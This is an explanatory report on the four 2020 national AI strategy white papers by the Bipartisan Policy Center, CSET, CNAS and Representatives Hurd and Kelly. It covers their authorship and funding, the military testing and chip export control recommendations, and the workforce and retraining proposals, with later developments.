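# The 2020 national AI strategy papers of the Bipartisan Policy Center, Georgetown's CSET and Representatives Hurd and Kelly

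## Who wrote the papers, and how

Between October 2019 and August 2020, the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a Washington think tank, worked with Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, on a national artificial intelligence strategy for Congress. The project produced four white papers, which are policy reports that recommend action but have no legal force.

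BPC published all four papers and wrote two of them alone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) co-wrote only the national security paper, though it often gets credit for the whole series. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, co-wrote the paper on research and development. BPC described this division of labour in *National AI Strategy Resolution a Critical Step*, its press release on the House resolution that grew out of the papers.

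| Paper | Authors | Release in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI and the Workforce* | BPC | 23 July |
| *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* | BPC and CSET | between 23 July and 6 August |
| *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership: AI Research & Development* | BPC and CNAS | about 6 August |
| *AI and Ethics* | BPC | 25 August |

Staff and outside experts seem to have written the papers, with guidance from Hurd and Kelly. BPC described all four papers as produced "in consultation with" the two legislators, and its *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanked both for their guidance throughout the drafting. Axios probably overstated their role in *U.S. should boost AI spending to compete with China, paper argues*, which described the research paper as "penned by" the legislators and the two think tanks.

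### The institutions and the two legislators

BPC is a non-profit that tries to broker policy between the parties, and it prides itself on working with committed partisans. In a 2023 letter to the Commerce Department, *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, BPC said its technology work began in late 2019 with this project. Its inexperience with the subject may be why it sought partners for the two papers that required the most specialist knowledge.

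Georgetown set up CSET in January 2019, inside its Walsh School of Foreign Service, to study how emerging technologies affect security, according to the institutional note in Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021). CNAS had been working on AI since at least March 2018, when it launched a task force on AI and national security. It followed this with a strategy report, *The American AI Century: A Blueprint for Action*, and presented it at an event whose transcript it published in January 2020 (CNAS 2020). Two of its authors, Martijn Rasser and Ainikki Riikonen, then worked on the BPC project. *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership* lists the earlier report among the works BPC and CNAS meant to advance.

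Hurd and Kelly already knew each other well from the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology, where he was chairman and she was the senior Democrat from 2015 to 2019 (Eversden, 2019, *Legislators want to know how the government should approach AI*). Hurd, a former undercover CIA officer, was already technically minded. At the project's launch, Kelly said that he had the view from 30,000 feet and she had the everyday person's view from 2,000. She said she did not have a technical bent and that technology had not been high on her list before she took the subcommittee post.

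The subcommittee held hearings on AI in 2018. That September, Hurd and Kelly published *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper on what the spread of AI meant for government policy. The 2020 papers were meant to continue that work.

They were also meant to fit around what the executive branch had already done. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), BPC and CSET listed three federal documents that the project would complement:

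- The Obama administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from October 2016. The Trump administration updated it in 2019.
- Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019 to start what he called the American AI Initiative. It directed agencies to promote AI research, open up federal data, retrain workers, adopt technical standards, build public trust and work with other countries.
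- The Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on how to regulate uses of AI. This was still a draft, which CSET's own page for *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* dates to 7 January 2020.

The three earlier federal AI plans all came from the White House or its offices. Congress had many AI bills but no plan of its own, and the Bipartisan Policy Center said it wanted to give Congress a list of actions it could take. Hurd argued that only Congress could set national priorities and fund research to match them.

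Congress had already assigned part of the question to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, Congress created NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to determine what the country needed for its security and defence. The commission, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was still at work while BPC was drafting its papers.

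### From announcement to launch

Hurd announced the project at an event in October 2019, probably BPC's own event on the future of AI, where he spoke in the middle of the month. (The notes in SIFMA's *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019) give the date as "Wednesday, October 15", but the 15th was a Tuesday.) He and Kelly announced it jointly on 24 October. Eversden reported that the two legislators had asked for BPC's help and expected the work to take some months.

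BPC first planned to convene an expert advisory group from business, academia, consumer advocacy, civil rights and national security, according to *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*. The announcement named four subjects, which roughly became those of the four papers: leadership in research, development and adoption; a regulatory environment that would protect fairness and privacy without stifling innovation; the workforce; and norms that would protect national and economic security.

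The consultation consisted of about half a dozen meetings. BPC's president, Jason Grumet, said that more than 80 organisations and individuals had contributed. A BPC spokesman told National Journal that officials from the White House science office and several other members of Congress also joined parts of the process (*As Congress pushes ‘piecemeal’ AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy*, 2020).

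Little about what happened in the meetings is public. The fullest account is from Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist at the Brookings Institution who moderated a session on bias with Hurd and Kelly. She recalled that the group struggled with whose principles should define a fair system and whether policymakers should look at an algorithm's inputs or its outputs. The participants did agree, she said, that any framework should start from ethical principles and minimize discrimination.

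The partner institutions helped draft the two joint papers. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, spoke for the national security paper and said it had been hard to fit the subject into 14 pages. Rasser spoke for the research paper. The two teams cannot have worked in isolation, because three recommendations appear in both papers in almost the same words. All three concern cooperation with allies, and one is that the government should adopt proposals by NSCAI.

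The workforce paper came out first, on 23 July 2020. Hurd later said this order was deliberate because AI would affect workers in every industry.

The national security paper came out in the last days of July or the first days of August 2020, although "June 2020" appears in the middle of a sentence in its online text, apparently a page footer copied by accident. National Journal reported on 23 July that the workforce paper was the first of the four and that the national security paper was still to come. Two weeks later, NextGov reported that both were out and that the research paper was announced that Thursday, 6 August. Smith, a reporter for the trade site MeriTalk, also put the research paper third. June is most likely when the text of the national security paper was finished or laid out.

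The ethics paper appeared on 25 August, the day of an online launch event for the whole series. BPC's machine-made transcript of the event, *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020), garbles names and some sentences but is clear enough on who took part. In an opening speech, Schmidt urged Congress and the executive branch to adopt the recommendations as quickly as possible. Grumet then interviewed Hurd and Kelly, who said they hoped to introduce a resolution in September. Chandler Morse, the head of the software company Workday's Washington office, chaired a second panel with Toner, Turner Lee and Rasser.

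### The people behind the papers

BPC's acknowledgements page lists 86 outside contributors. Nine came from CSET, more than from any other organisation, which may be one source of the belief that CSET wrote everything. They were Toner, Carrick Flynn, Danny Hague, Andrew Imbrie, Saif Khan, Rita Konaev, Jason Matheny (CSET's founding director), Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Remco Zwetsloot. Two, Rasser and Riikonen, came from CNAS. The page does not group people by paper or distinguish writers from people who came to a meeting or commented on a draft, so being listed is weak evidence of authorship.

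Among BPC's staff, the page credits Jordan LaPier, Michele Nellenbach, Matt Sifert, John Soroushian, Jason Fichtner and Meron Yohannes with "valuable insights", and Niña Ledonio and Alex Trollip with contributions from the project's start. Matt McMurray of Kelly's office and Connor Pfeiffer of Hurd's were the aides closest to the work.

The list also includes three other House members, and aides to three more representatives and two senators. All eight offices were Democratic. The project had one sponsor from each party, but Hurd's was the only Republican office on the list, and he had already decided to leave Congress at the end of the year.

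Hurd went on to sit on OpenAI's board until 2023 and ran briefly for the Republican presidential nomination that year. He later became chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, the post he held when he spoke on the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* panel. Kelly stayed in the House and announced a run for the Senate in 2025. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left in November 2023, after she and other directors tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

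### Funders, critics and a small circle

Nine companies paid for the project: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Several had a direct stake in the subject. Palantir sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies, Amazon sells them cloud computing, and regulation of automated hiring would affect Workday's personnel software. Seven of the funders also had employees among the 86 contributors, thirteen in all, and the chief executive of an eighth, Cotiviti, had spoken at BPC's event in October 2019.

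The most visible case is Morse, who chaired the launch. He based one question to the panel on the project's call for a voluntary framework to manage AI's risks, and a sceptic could fairly object that his employer stood to gain if such rules remained voluntary. But on the same panel, Turner Lee argued that uses of AI in credit, employment and health care might need federal regulation, and that the government should fund enforcement against discrimination. Nothing in the public record ties a particular recommendation to a particular funder, but the record does not rule out influence either, because BPC's page omits how much the companies gave and what they saw before publication.

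BPC published the funders' names next to those of the contributors, so readers can compare them. It also consulted people with no reason to favor the industry, including Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, Erinn Martin of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, three people from the National Fair Housing Alliance, and three from the AI Now Institute at New York University, among them Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the large technology companies. According to a notice on the page, a listing "does not indicate an endorsement of the papers' findings". This protects the critics, since their names show only that BPC asked for their views, not that they agreed with the papers.

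The overlap with NSCAI seems to me a different sort of problem, because it affects how much weight to give the project's most prominent endorsement.

Matheny was a commissioner of NSCAI while he ran CSET. He appears under both titles in the witness list for the House Budget Committee's hearing *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce* (2020). Robert Work, NSCAI's vice chair, had been CNAS's senior counselor for defense and a co-chair of its AI task force, as the transcript of CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018) shows. Schmidt brought up both men's ties at the launch. He noted that his commission and BPC had divided the subject similarly, and attributed this to either "common wisdom or common delusion". He added that the group of people having the conversation was too small.

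The national security and research papers recommend that the government adopt outright several proposals from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). When Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, praised the papers, he was therefore partly praising its work. Agreement between the papers and the commission is poor evidence that separate inquiries reached the same answer.

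The press drew on the same few people. On 23 July, National Journal quoted Rasser as an outside expert who hoped the long-awaited Hurd and Kelly strategy would bring some order to Congress's piecemeal bills. The third paper came out two weeks later, with his own institution as co-author.

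## The national security paper

The second of the four papers came out on 30 July 2020, judging by WIRED's *What's this? A bipartisan plan for AI and national security* (2020). BPC had set out to give Congress a list of actions, but only a couple of the paper's 25 recommendations mention Congress by name. Most are for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State and Commerce, which would leave Congress mainly to fund and supervise the work.

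### Trust and testing

In the paper, BPC and CSET were most cautious about machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote. They gave two reasons to distrust it in war. Such systems are brittle, meaning that they malfunction in unexpected ways when given unfamiliar inputs, which an enemy can supply on purpose. They are also opaque, so even experts struggle to explain why a system produced a particular output.

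The military checked new equipment through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which relies on exhaustive trials before anyone uses the system. But a machine-learning system turns inputs into outputs through numerical functions that nobody wrote by hand, and it has too many possible outputs for engineers to test them all in advance. In 2020 agencies had no settled practice for checking these systems and used informal tests. BPC and CSET pointed to an alternative from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers keep verifying a system as they develop and update it.

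The paper therefore recommends limiting machine learning to work that is not safety-critical until the technology becomes much more reliable, interpretable and secure (Recommendation 21). Recommendation 22 would fund NIST, the federal standards agency, to lead the search for better testing practices. Recommendation 23 would fund basic research on the problem through the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

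To sort military uses by risk, the paper borrowed three classes from a 2019 study by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, summarised them:

- Enterprise AI runs in slow, controlled settings where a failure may cost little. Managing health records at military hospitals is an example.
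- Mission-support AI helps people during operations. RAND's example is Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help analysts get through large amounts of drone video.
- Operational AI is part of a weapon system. It has to work at speed against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and its failures can kill people.

BPC and CSET judged current machine learning unfit for operational uses and for many mission-support ones. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that Maven had proved its value in the campaign against Islamic State. Recommendation 21 also gives no test for when a system is reliable enough, so an agency that wanted to go ahead could decide for itself that its system was.

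The first eight recommendations apply the same caution to particular kinds of military work. Recommendation 1 is to put logistics and maintenance first. WIRED noted that a focus on back-office systems could bring large contracts to companies such as Amazon, one of the project's funders. Recommendation 2 is for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the AI offices of the armed services to plan together. Recommendation 3 is for a report on realistic dates for autonomous vehicles, because commercial self-driving software is not designed for combat.

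Recommendations 4 and 5 concern the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under these recommendations, the department should work out how to apply the principles throughout a system's life and consider how to explain them to humanitarian and civil society groups. Under Recommendation 8, military lawyers should settle how courts-martial assign blame when an autonomous system does harm.

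Recommendations 6 and 7 call for research on trust between people and machines and for more attention to safety when the two work as a team. The evidence on whether people trust machines too little or too much was contested. At the launch, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript, Schmidt gave a reason to worry about too much trust. He supported the doctrine of keeping a human in the loop, but he doubted that someone under attack would stop to debate the accuracy of a system telling them to press the button.

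Military practice has since gone well beyond recommendation 21. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises both predictive maintenance, which BPC and CSET wanted to come first, and decision-support tools for combat. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of Project Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India, Palantir, another of the BPC project's funders, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

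Choosing targets is safety-critical on any ordinary reading, so recommendation 21 would have delayed this use until the technology met a higher standard. But the weaknesses the paper described may not have caused the deaths at Minab, because outdated intelligence can mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine. If the reports of over-reliance are right, that is the danger the paper urged the Pentagon to study in recommendation 6.

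### Measuring rivals

BPC and CSET complained that people who talked about an AI race rarely said what winning would mean. They described two ways to compare countries. A capabilities-based approach counts what a country has and produces: research funding, papers and patents, attendance at the main AI conferences, and chip factories and the tools inside them. A conditions-based approach looks at what allows a country to keep producing those things, including its supply of talent, its universities, access to labelled data, privacy law, supply chains and openness to foreign research.

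China's chip industry in 2020 is a good test of the difference. The figures below come from *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, by Khan and Flynn (2020), two of the project's CSET contributors.

| Approach | Indicator | China, around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of world chip factory capacity | 15.2%, up from 8% in 2007 |
| Capabilities | The same share, weighted towards advanced chips | 3% |
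| Capabilities | Share of world output of chipmaking tools | about 2% |
| Conditions | Source of tools | the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the market |
| Conditions | Talent | perhaps a thousand engineers recruited from Taiwan's chip industry |
| Conditions | Finance | subsidies worth over 40% of revenue at SMIC, the leading chipmaker, against roughly 1–3% at Intel, TSMC and Samsung |

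When weighted for quality, the country's gains are a fifth of those in the first row, which alone would suggest that it was catching up fast. The conditions suggest that even these gains depended on foreign tools, foreign engineers and state money. A change of policy by three governments could therefore undo them, and the paper bases its chip recommendations on this reasoning.

Recommendation 18 is that the intelligence agencies adopt and refine both kinds of measure. Recommendation 19 is to improve America's own conditions through partnerships with industry, shared computing and testing facilities, and a funding strategy that draws on government, companies, universities and philanthropy. Recommendation 20 is to create a national centre to collect and analyse technical information, which CSET proposed again in a set of one-page briefs for the next administration.

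Neither list of indicators includes electricity, which now looks like a significant omission. CNAS (2025) argued that China can narrow the gap in computing power by running large numbers of weaker chips. This uses more energy, but China is adding new energy sources ten times faster than the United States.

### Allies and adversaries

Nine of the 25 recommendations are about other countries, and most of those concern allies. At the launch, Toner argued for this focus on allies with figures she credited to a colleague, Melissa Flagg. In 1960 the United States accounted for almost 70% of the world's spending on research and development. By 2018 its share was below 30%, but together with a fairly small number of close allies it accounted for more than half.

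Under Recommendations 9 and 10, the government would take an active part in international talks on AI norms and bring allies into American work on technical standards. Under Recommendation 12, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would work with allies to plan how to use AI, make their systems compatible, pool money for cloud computing, and share non-sensitive data and testing standards.

The other three recommendations on allies also appear in the research paper, and Rasser presented versions of them at the launch as that paper's recommendations. Under Recommendation 11, the National Science Foundation would set up research teams with its foreign counterparts. Under Recommendation 13, Congress, the White House and the defence secretary would adopt NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) on military and intelligence cooperation, starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership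 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Recommendation 14 proposes international prize competitions, along with grants and loans for staff exchanges.

The web version of the paper repeats recommendation 13 as recommendation 15, so it contains only 24 different recommendations. The missing recommendation was probably about engaging with Russia and China on AI safety, since that is the subject of the sentence before the repeat and the two recommendations after it.

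In Recommendation 16, the paper supports unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on AI safety and military doctrine. Diplomats call such talks "track 2" when only non-government experts attend and "track 1.5" when officials join them. Under Recommendation 17, the State Department and allies would explore confidence-building measures and crisis communications with both countries, in case an AI system starts or worsens an unintended confrontation. Imbrie and Kania had examined the same danger in a CSET policy brief, warning that military competition in AI could undermine deterrence.

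Toner compared this with the early nuclear age. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript, she cited the hotline between American and Soviet leaders and permissive action links, devices fitted to nuclear weapons to prevent accidental use. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union, she said, because everyone was safer if both sides had it. US-Soviet relations were then much more hostile than US-China relations in 2020.

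The comparison with the hotline applies to AI more easily than the one with permissive action links. A permissive action link was a working device that one government could describe to another. The paper's account of TEVV suggests that machine learning had no equivalent in 2020, since nobody yet knew how to make such systems dependable.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told WIRED that China and Russia had not taken such programmes seriously during the Cold War or since, most recently in cybersecurity. He did support restricting chip exports to China.

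One unofficial channel with China has lasted, a track 2 dialogue on AI in national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. It began before the paper and did not result from it. Its most visible product is a shared vocabulary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The glossary is useful groundwork but falls far short of the crisis procedures in recommendation 17.

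### The case for chip controls

The paper's last two recommendations had the most at stake commercially, and the reasoning for them starts from the cost of computing. BPC and CSET wrote that the best AI chips can beat older general-purpose chips by a factor of more than 10,000 in speed and efficiency. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* estimates that the latest manufacturing makes a chip at least 10 times more cost-effective, and that specialised design multiplies that gain by between 10 and 1,000. The combined gain is 100 to 10,000 times, and the national security paper quoted the top of that range.

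In 2020 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea made these chips at 5 nanometres (nm), then the most advanced size, and the American company Intel hoped to follow. Recommendation 24 is for the State and Commerce departments to get allies, especially Taiwan and South Korea, to match existing American controls on advanced AI chips for Chinese and Russian military users. Civilian customers in China could still buy the chips.

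China could get around such a rule by making its own chips, and it was spending tens of billions of dollars on factories, but it had to import the tools. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Recommendation 25 was therefore that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands control exports of tools for making chips at or below the sizes named in the existing US control list and that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. The threshold for lithography was 45 nm.

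A threshold already existed, but officials decided licence applications case by case and approved most of them, and China had reached 14 nm chip production with the machines it bought. Under presumptive denial, officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant showed a reason to grant it. If every supplier country did this consistently, BPC and CSET argued, China would have to develop and run its AI on 65 nm chips, the next size up from 45 nm. That would cost 25 times as much as using 5 nm chips, so computing that cost an American laboratory $20 million would cost a Chinese one $500 million.

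The paper does not show how it reached the factor of 25. It probably came from CSET's cost model, which Khan and Flynn used to compare the cost of making chips of different sizes and running them for three years. They also estimated that as existing tools in China's factories wore out, the country's share of world capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-weighted share from 3% to 0.2%.

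BPC and CSET argued that toolmakers would find other buyers if they lost China, a big customer, because the world would need the same number of chips wherever companies made them. They expected factories in other countries to expand to supply Chinese buyers, and to need the tools that China could not get. Khan and Flynn accepted that toolmakers might lose revenue in the near term, since Chinese subsidies had been paying for many of their sales, and suggested joint research funding as compensation.

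### How the controls have worked

Governments have since adopted parts of this policy. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) trace the sequence in *The Lithography Loophole*. The Netherlands has blocked exports of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, since 2019, before the paper appeared. The Biden administration introduced controls on chipmaking tools in 2022. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict sales to China.

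No public evidence links these decisions to the BPC paper. CSET was making the same case in its own publications, so any officials who took the idea from its researchers could have found it there.

The controls left a large gap in their coverage of older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and sharpen the image with a layer of water, a method called immersion. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times, a factory can print much finer features with these machines than a single exposure allows. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the Dutch government did not extend its controls to advanced immersion machines until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime.

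Khan and Flynn had already warned, in a footnote to their April 2020 paper, that the wording of the existing controls did not cover the more advanced immersion machines, and they called for a fix. Recommendation 25 took its threshold from the same official control lists without mentioning the flaw.

SMIC used immersion machines to make and sell 7 nm chips in 2022, and is developing a 5 nm process. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that this process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips usable. The added cost is large, but far below a factor of 25. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for manufacturing alone and the other includes running the chips. The 2020 forecast was also conditional on the supplier countries enforcing the threshold consistently, so the comparison does not refute it.

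China still makes few advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres put its output at 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led industry. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but most of those used TSMC-made parts that Huawei had imported before sanctions stopped the supply. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million of the central processing parts, and Fedasiuk and Torres think China's existing machines can almost certainly print that many. Memory and packaging remain bottlenecks.

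The paper's answer on revenue has never been properly tested, because toolmakers kept selling to China. Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion machines that the Dutch company ASML sold in 2024, and China provided more than a third of its revenue. These sales help explain why allies have been reluctant to impose restrictions. Recommendation 25 depended on Dutch and Japanese consent but included no plan in case either country refused. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would set a timetable for diplomacy and then have the United States impose tighter controls alone. Fedasiuk and Torres also want a presumption of denial for all of China, much as BPC and CSET did in 2020.

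Critics also argue that controls push China to build the industry they are meant to deny it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But China wanted independence in chips by 2030 even before the controls, according to Khan and Flynn, although little of its money was going into tools. That has changed, and CNAS described a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and attempts to build immersion machines in China. The controls probably did not create the goal, but they gave Chinese chipmakers a much stronger reason to buy Chinese tools.

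The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) traces the dispute to how soon AI will become transformative and how good China's chips will be by then. If AI becomes transformative in two or three years, a temporary lead in computing could matter a great deal. Over a longer period, China has more time to replace what it cannot buy.

American policy on the chips themselves now extends well beyond the military users in recommendation 24. The Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised stronger enforcement. A year later, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling and loopholes still appeared to have let vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology reach China.

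Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips, which the 2020 paper did not discuss. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026 with a rule on sales to foreign data centres, described by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Exporters now need licences for five more countries. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), named them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, while House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia.

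## The workforce and research papers

The workforce and research papers focus on speeding up a country's own progress in AI. Their 39 recommendations cover the people, money and computing power that a country needs to lead. Export controls can slow a rival, but they do not speed up the country that imposes them. At the launch, Schmidt said that blocking strategies may feel good for a little while but that it is always better to outrun competitors, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript.

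### The AI talent gap

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce* (2020) distinguishes between two problems. One is the AI talent gap, a shortage of data scientists, software engineers and others who can build AI systems. The other is the disruption other workers face as AI changes or eliminates their jobs.

The second group is far larger. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), software developers of all kinds make up slightly less than 1% of American workers. Even if that share doubled, there would be fewer developers than fast-food and counter workers.

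BPC chose not to define AI talent formally and did not estimate the size of the shortage. Its best evidence was that companies were hiring away the people who would have trained the next generation. The share of new computer science PhDs who chose the private sector over academia had risen from 38% to 57% in about a decade, and 89% of faculty members in one survey said it was hard to hire and keep AI experts.

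BPC therefore wanted the government to study grants that reward AI researchers for teaching (Recommendation 18) and ways for qualified people in industry to teach at universities (Recommendation 19). The Labor Department would work with companies to add AI jobs to O*NET, the federal database of occupations and the skills they require (Recommendation 5). Federal agencies would check that their hiring rules did not exclude self-taught applicants (Recommendation 6) and recruit AI staff with a mix of skills, including ethics (Recommendation 10). The Education Department would advise universities on adding ethics and liberal arts to technical degrees (Recommendation 11). Recommendations 1 to 3 would direct money and recruiting effort to under-represented communities, both for fairness and because BPC saw these communities as an untapped source of talent.

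None of the 25 numbered recommendations is about visas or green cards. This is an obvious omission, because more than half of the American AI workforce came from abroad, as did about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields. BPC warned that the share of Indian and Chinese graduates who stay in the country falls by several percentage points for each extra year they wait for a green card, but it asked only for a "bipartisan approach" to immigration.

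CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) had urged Congress to raise the annual cap of 85,000 on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and to remove it for people with advanced degrees. CNAS argued that training a new cohort of American scientists would take a generation, while immigrants could start at once. The research paper it wrote with BPC eight months later contains neither proposal, probably because the project needed support from both parties in an election year, but these were the quickest remedy.

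### Which tasks machines can do

For the wider workforce, BPC treated a job as a series of tasks and asked which ones AI could take over. It expected machines to do routine, repetitive work, whether physical or mental. It thought they were less likely to do work that needs creative intelligence, such as coming up with ideas and solving problems, or social intelligence, such as persuading people and caring for them.

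Automating a task does not always eliminate the job. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' cash handling, but the number of tellers rose because they had more time for customers. Automation may still eliminate supermarket cashiers' jobs.

To show the scale of the problem, BPC used estimates from a 2019 Brookings Institution study:

| Share of a job's tasks exposed to automation by 2030 | American jobs | Share of employment |
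|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 36 million | about 25% |
| 30–70% | 52 million | about 36% |
| Up to 30% | 57 million | 39% |

A job with 20 equally important tasks counts as highly exposed if machines could do 14 of them. The estimate does not show whether the employer would then cut the job or give the worker more time for the other six, so the 36 million figure is not a forecast of job losses.

Forecasts of which occupations would shrink have a poor record. The National Academies reviewed a well-known study by Frey and Osborne, which put the chance of computerisation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. Employment in those occupations grew by 19% in the seven years after the study's publication in 2017. Job counts can also miss a fall in earnings. London has as many taxi drivers as ever, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived, because satellite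 navigation had made their knowledge of the streets less valuable.

BPC's list of tasks safe from AI has held up poorly. BPC correctly predicted that AI would improve the reading of mammograms. In a Swedish trial reported by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. But BPC also said that AI could not show empathy when telling a patient she has cancer. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine, health professionals rated a chatbot's written answers to patients' questions as empathetic far more often than doctors' answers. This weakens BPC's claim but does not disprove it, because answering strangers online is much easier than breaking bad news in person.

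Creative and technical work has changed faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. Decrypt reported that AI was writing most of Google's production code by October 2026, although about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

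The Google figures suggest that analysing work by task was sensible, even though BPC misjudged which tasks were safe. They also complicate the idea of a talent gap, since writing software was among the scarce skills that BPC wanted more people to learn. Two of BPC's more cautious recommendations have held up better. Recommendation 4 would have the government regularly reassess which jobs AI was disrupting and whether training and safety-net programmes were adequate. Recommendation 12 would have it spread training money across many kinds of work instead of assuming that everyone should learn to program.

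### Paying for retraining

BPC thought one of the hardest problems in retraining was deciding whether the worker, the employer or the government should pay. Its proposals would draw funding from all three.

The government's share would come partly through Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from low-income families. In 2020 they generally did not cover courses shorter than 15 weeks, which excluded much of what BPC called last-mile training, short courses in the specific technical and soft skills an employer needs. For-profit academies ran most of these courses, often at high prices and without accreditation. BPC wanted federal departments to recognise the courses and study how to accredit the successful ones (Recommendation 7), to favour them and apprenticeships in grant competitions (Recommendation 8), and to let students pay for them with Pell Grants (Recommendation 9). The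 web version of BPC's *AI and the Workforce* proposes only a Pell pilot programme.

Senators Tim Kaine and Rob Portman had already sponsored a bill to extend Pell Grants to short courses. Congress adopted the idea in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which opened the grants to job training courses of 8 to 15 weeks from 1 July 2026. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% of those who finish find work. The law is stricter than BPC's proposal, which asked for "high-quality" programmes without saying how to judge quality.

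Lifelong Learning Accounts would split the cost of training between workers and employers (Recommendation 21). They resemble 401(k) retirement accounts. The worker pays in regularly, the employer matches the money up to an annual limit, and the worker spends it on training with help from a career adviser. If a worker saves $50 a month and the employer matches each dollar up to $400 a year, the account holds $3,000 after three years, $1,800 of it from the worker. Spending the money on anything other than education could bring a tax penalty.

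The weakness of matched skills savings accounts is that people on low wages, who often do the most routine work, have the least to save, and employers match only what they put in. State and local schemes had also stalled for lack of public money to run them. Members of Congress had introduced bills for such accounts in 2007 and 2018. The idea still has supporters, and an opinion piece on Fox News, *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, called for portable, tax-advantaged "skills savings accounts".

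BPC also wanted Congress to consider a tax credit for employers who train their staff (Recommendation 22). Companies could immediately deduct spending on equipment and research and claim credits for it, but only some training costs got similar treatment. A $1,000 credit saves a company $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves it $210 at the 21% corporate tax rate. BPC did not propose a rate for the credit. Both parties had already introduced bills with the same aim. Employers seem to have remained reluctant to train staff after the paper was published. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* cites a finding that 82% of workers say their organisations have not offered training in AI tools.

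Recommendation 23 would merge the main tax credits for higher education, and Recommendation 24 would let families use 529 plans, which are tax-favoured college savings accounts, for job training. BPC concedes in its web version that tax breaks may be an inefficient way to help students. It addressed the 529 proposal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the states, although the tax code defines which expenses qualify. Congress widened that definition in the 2025 law to cover many job credentials.

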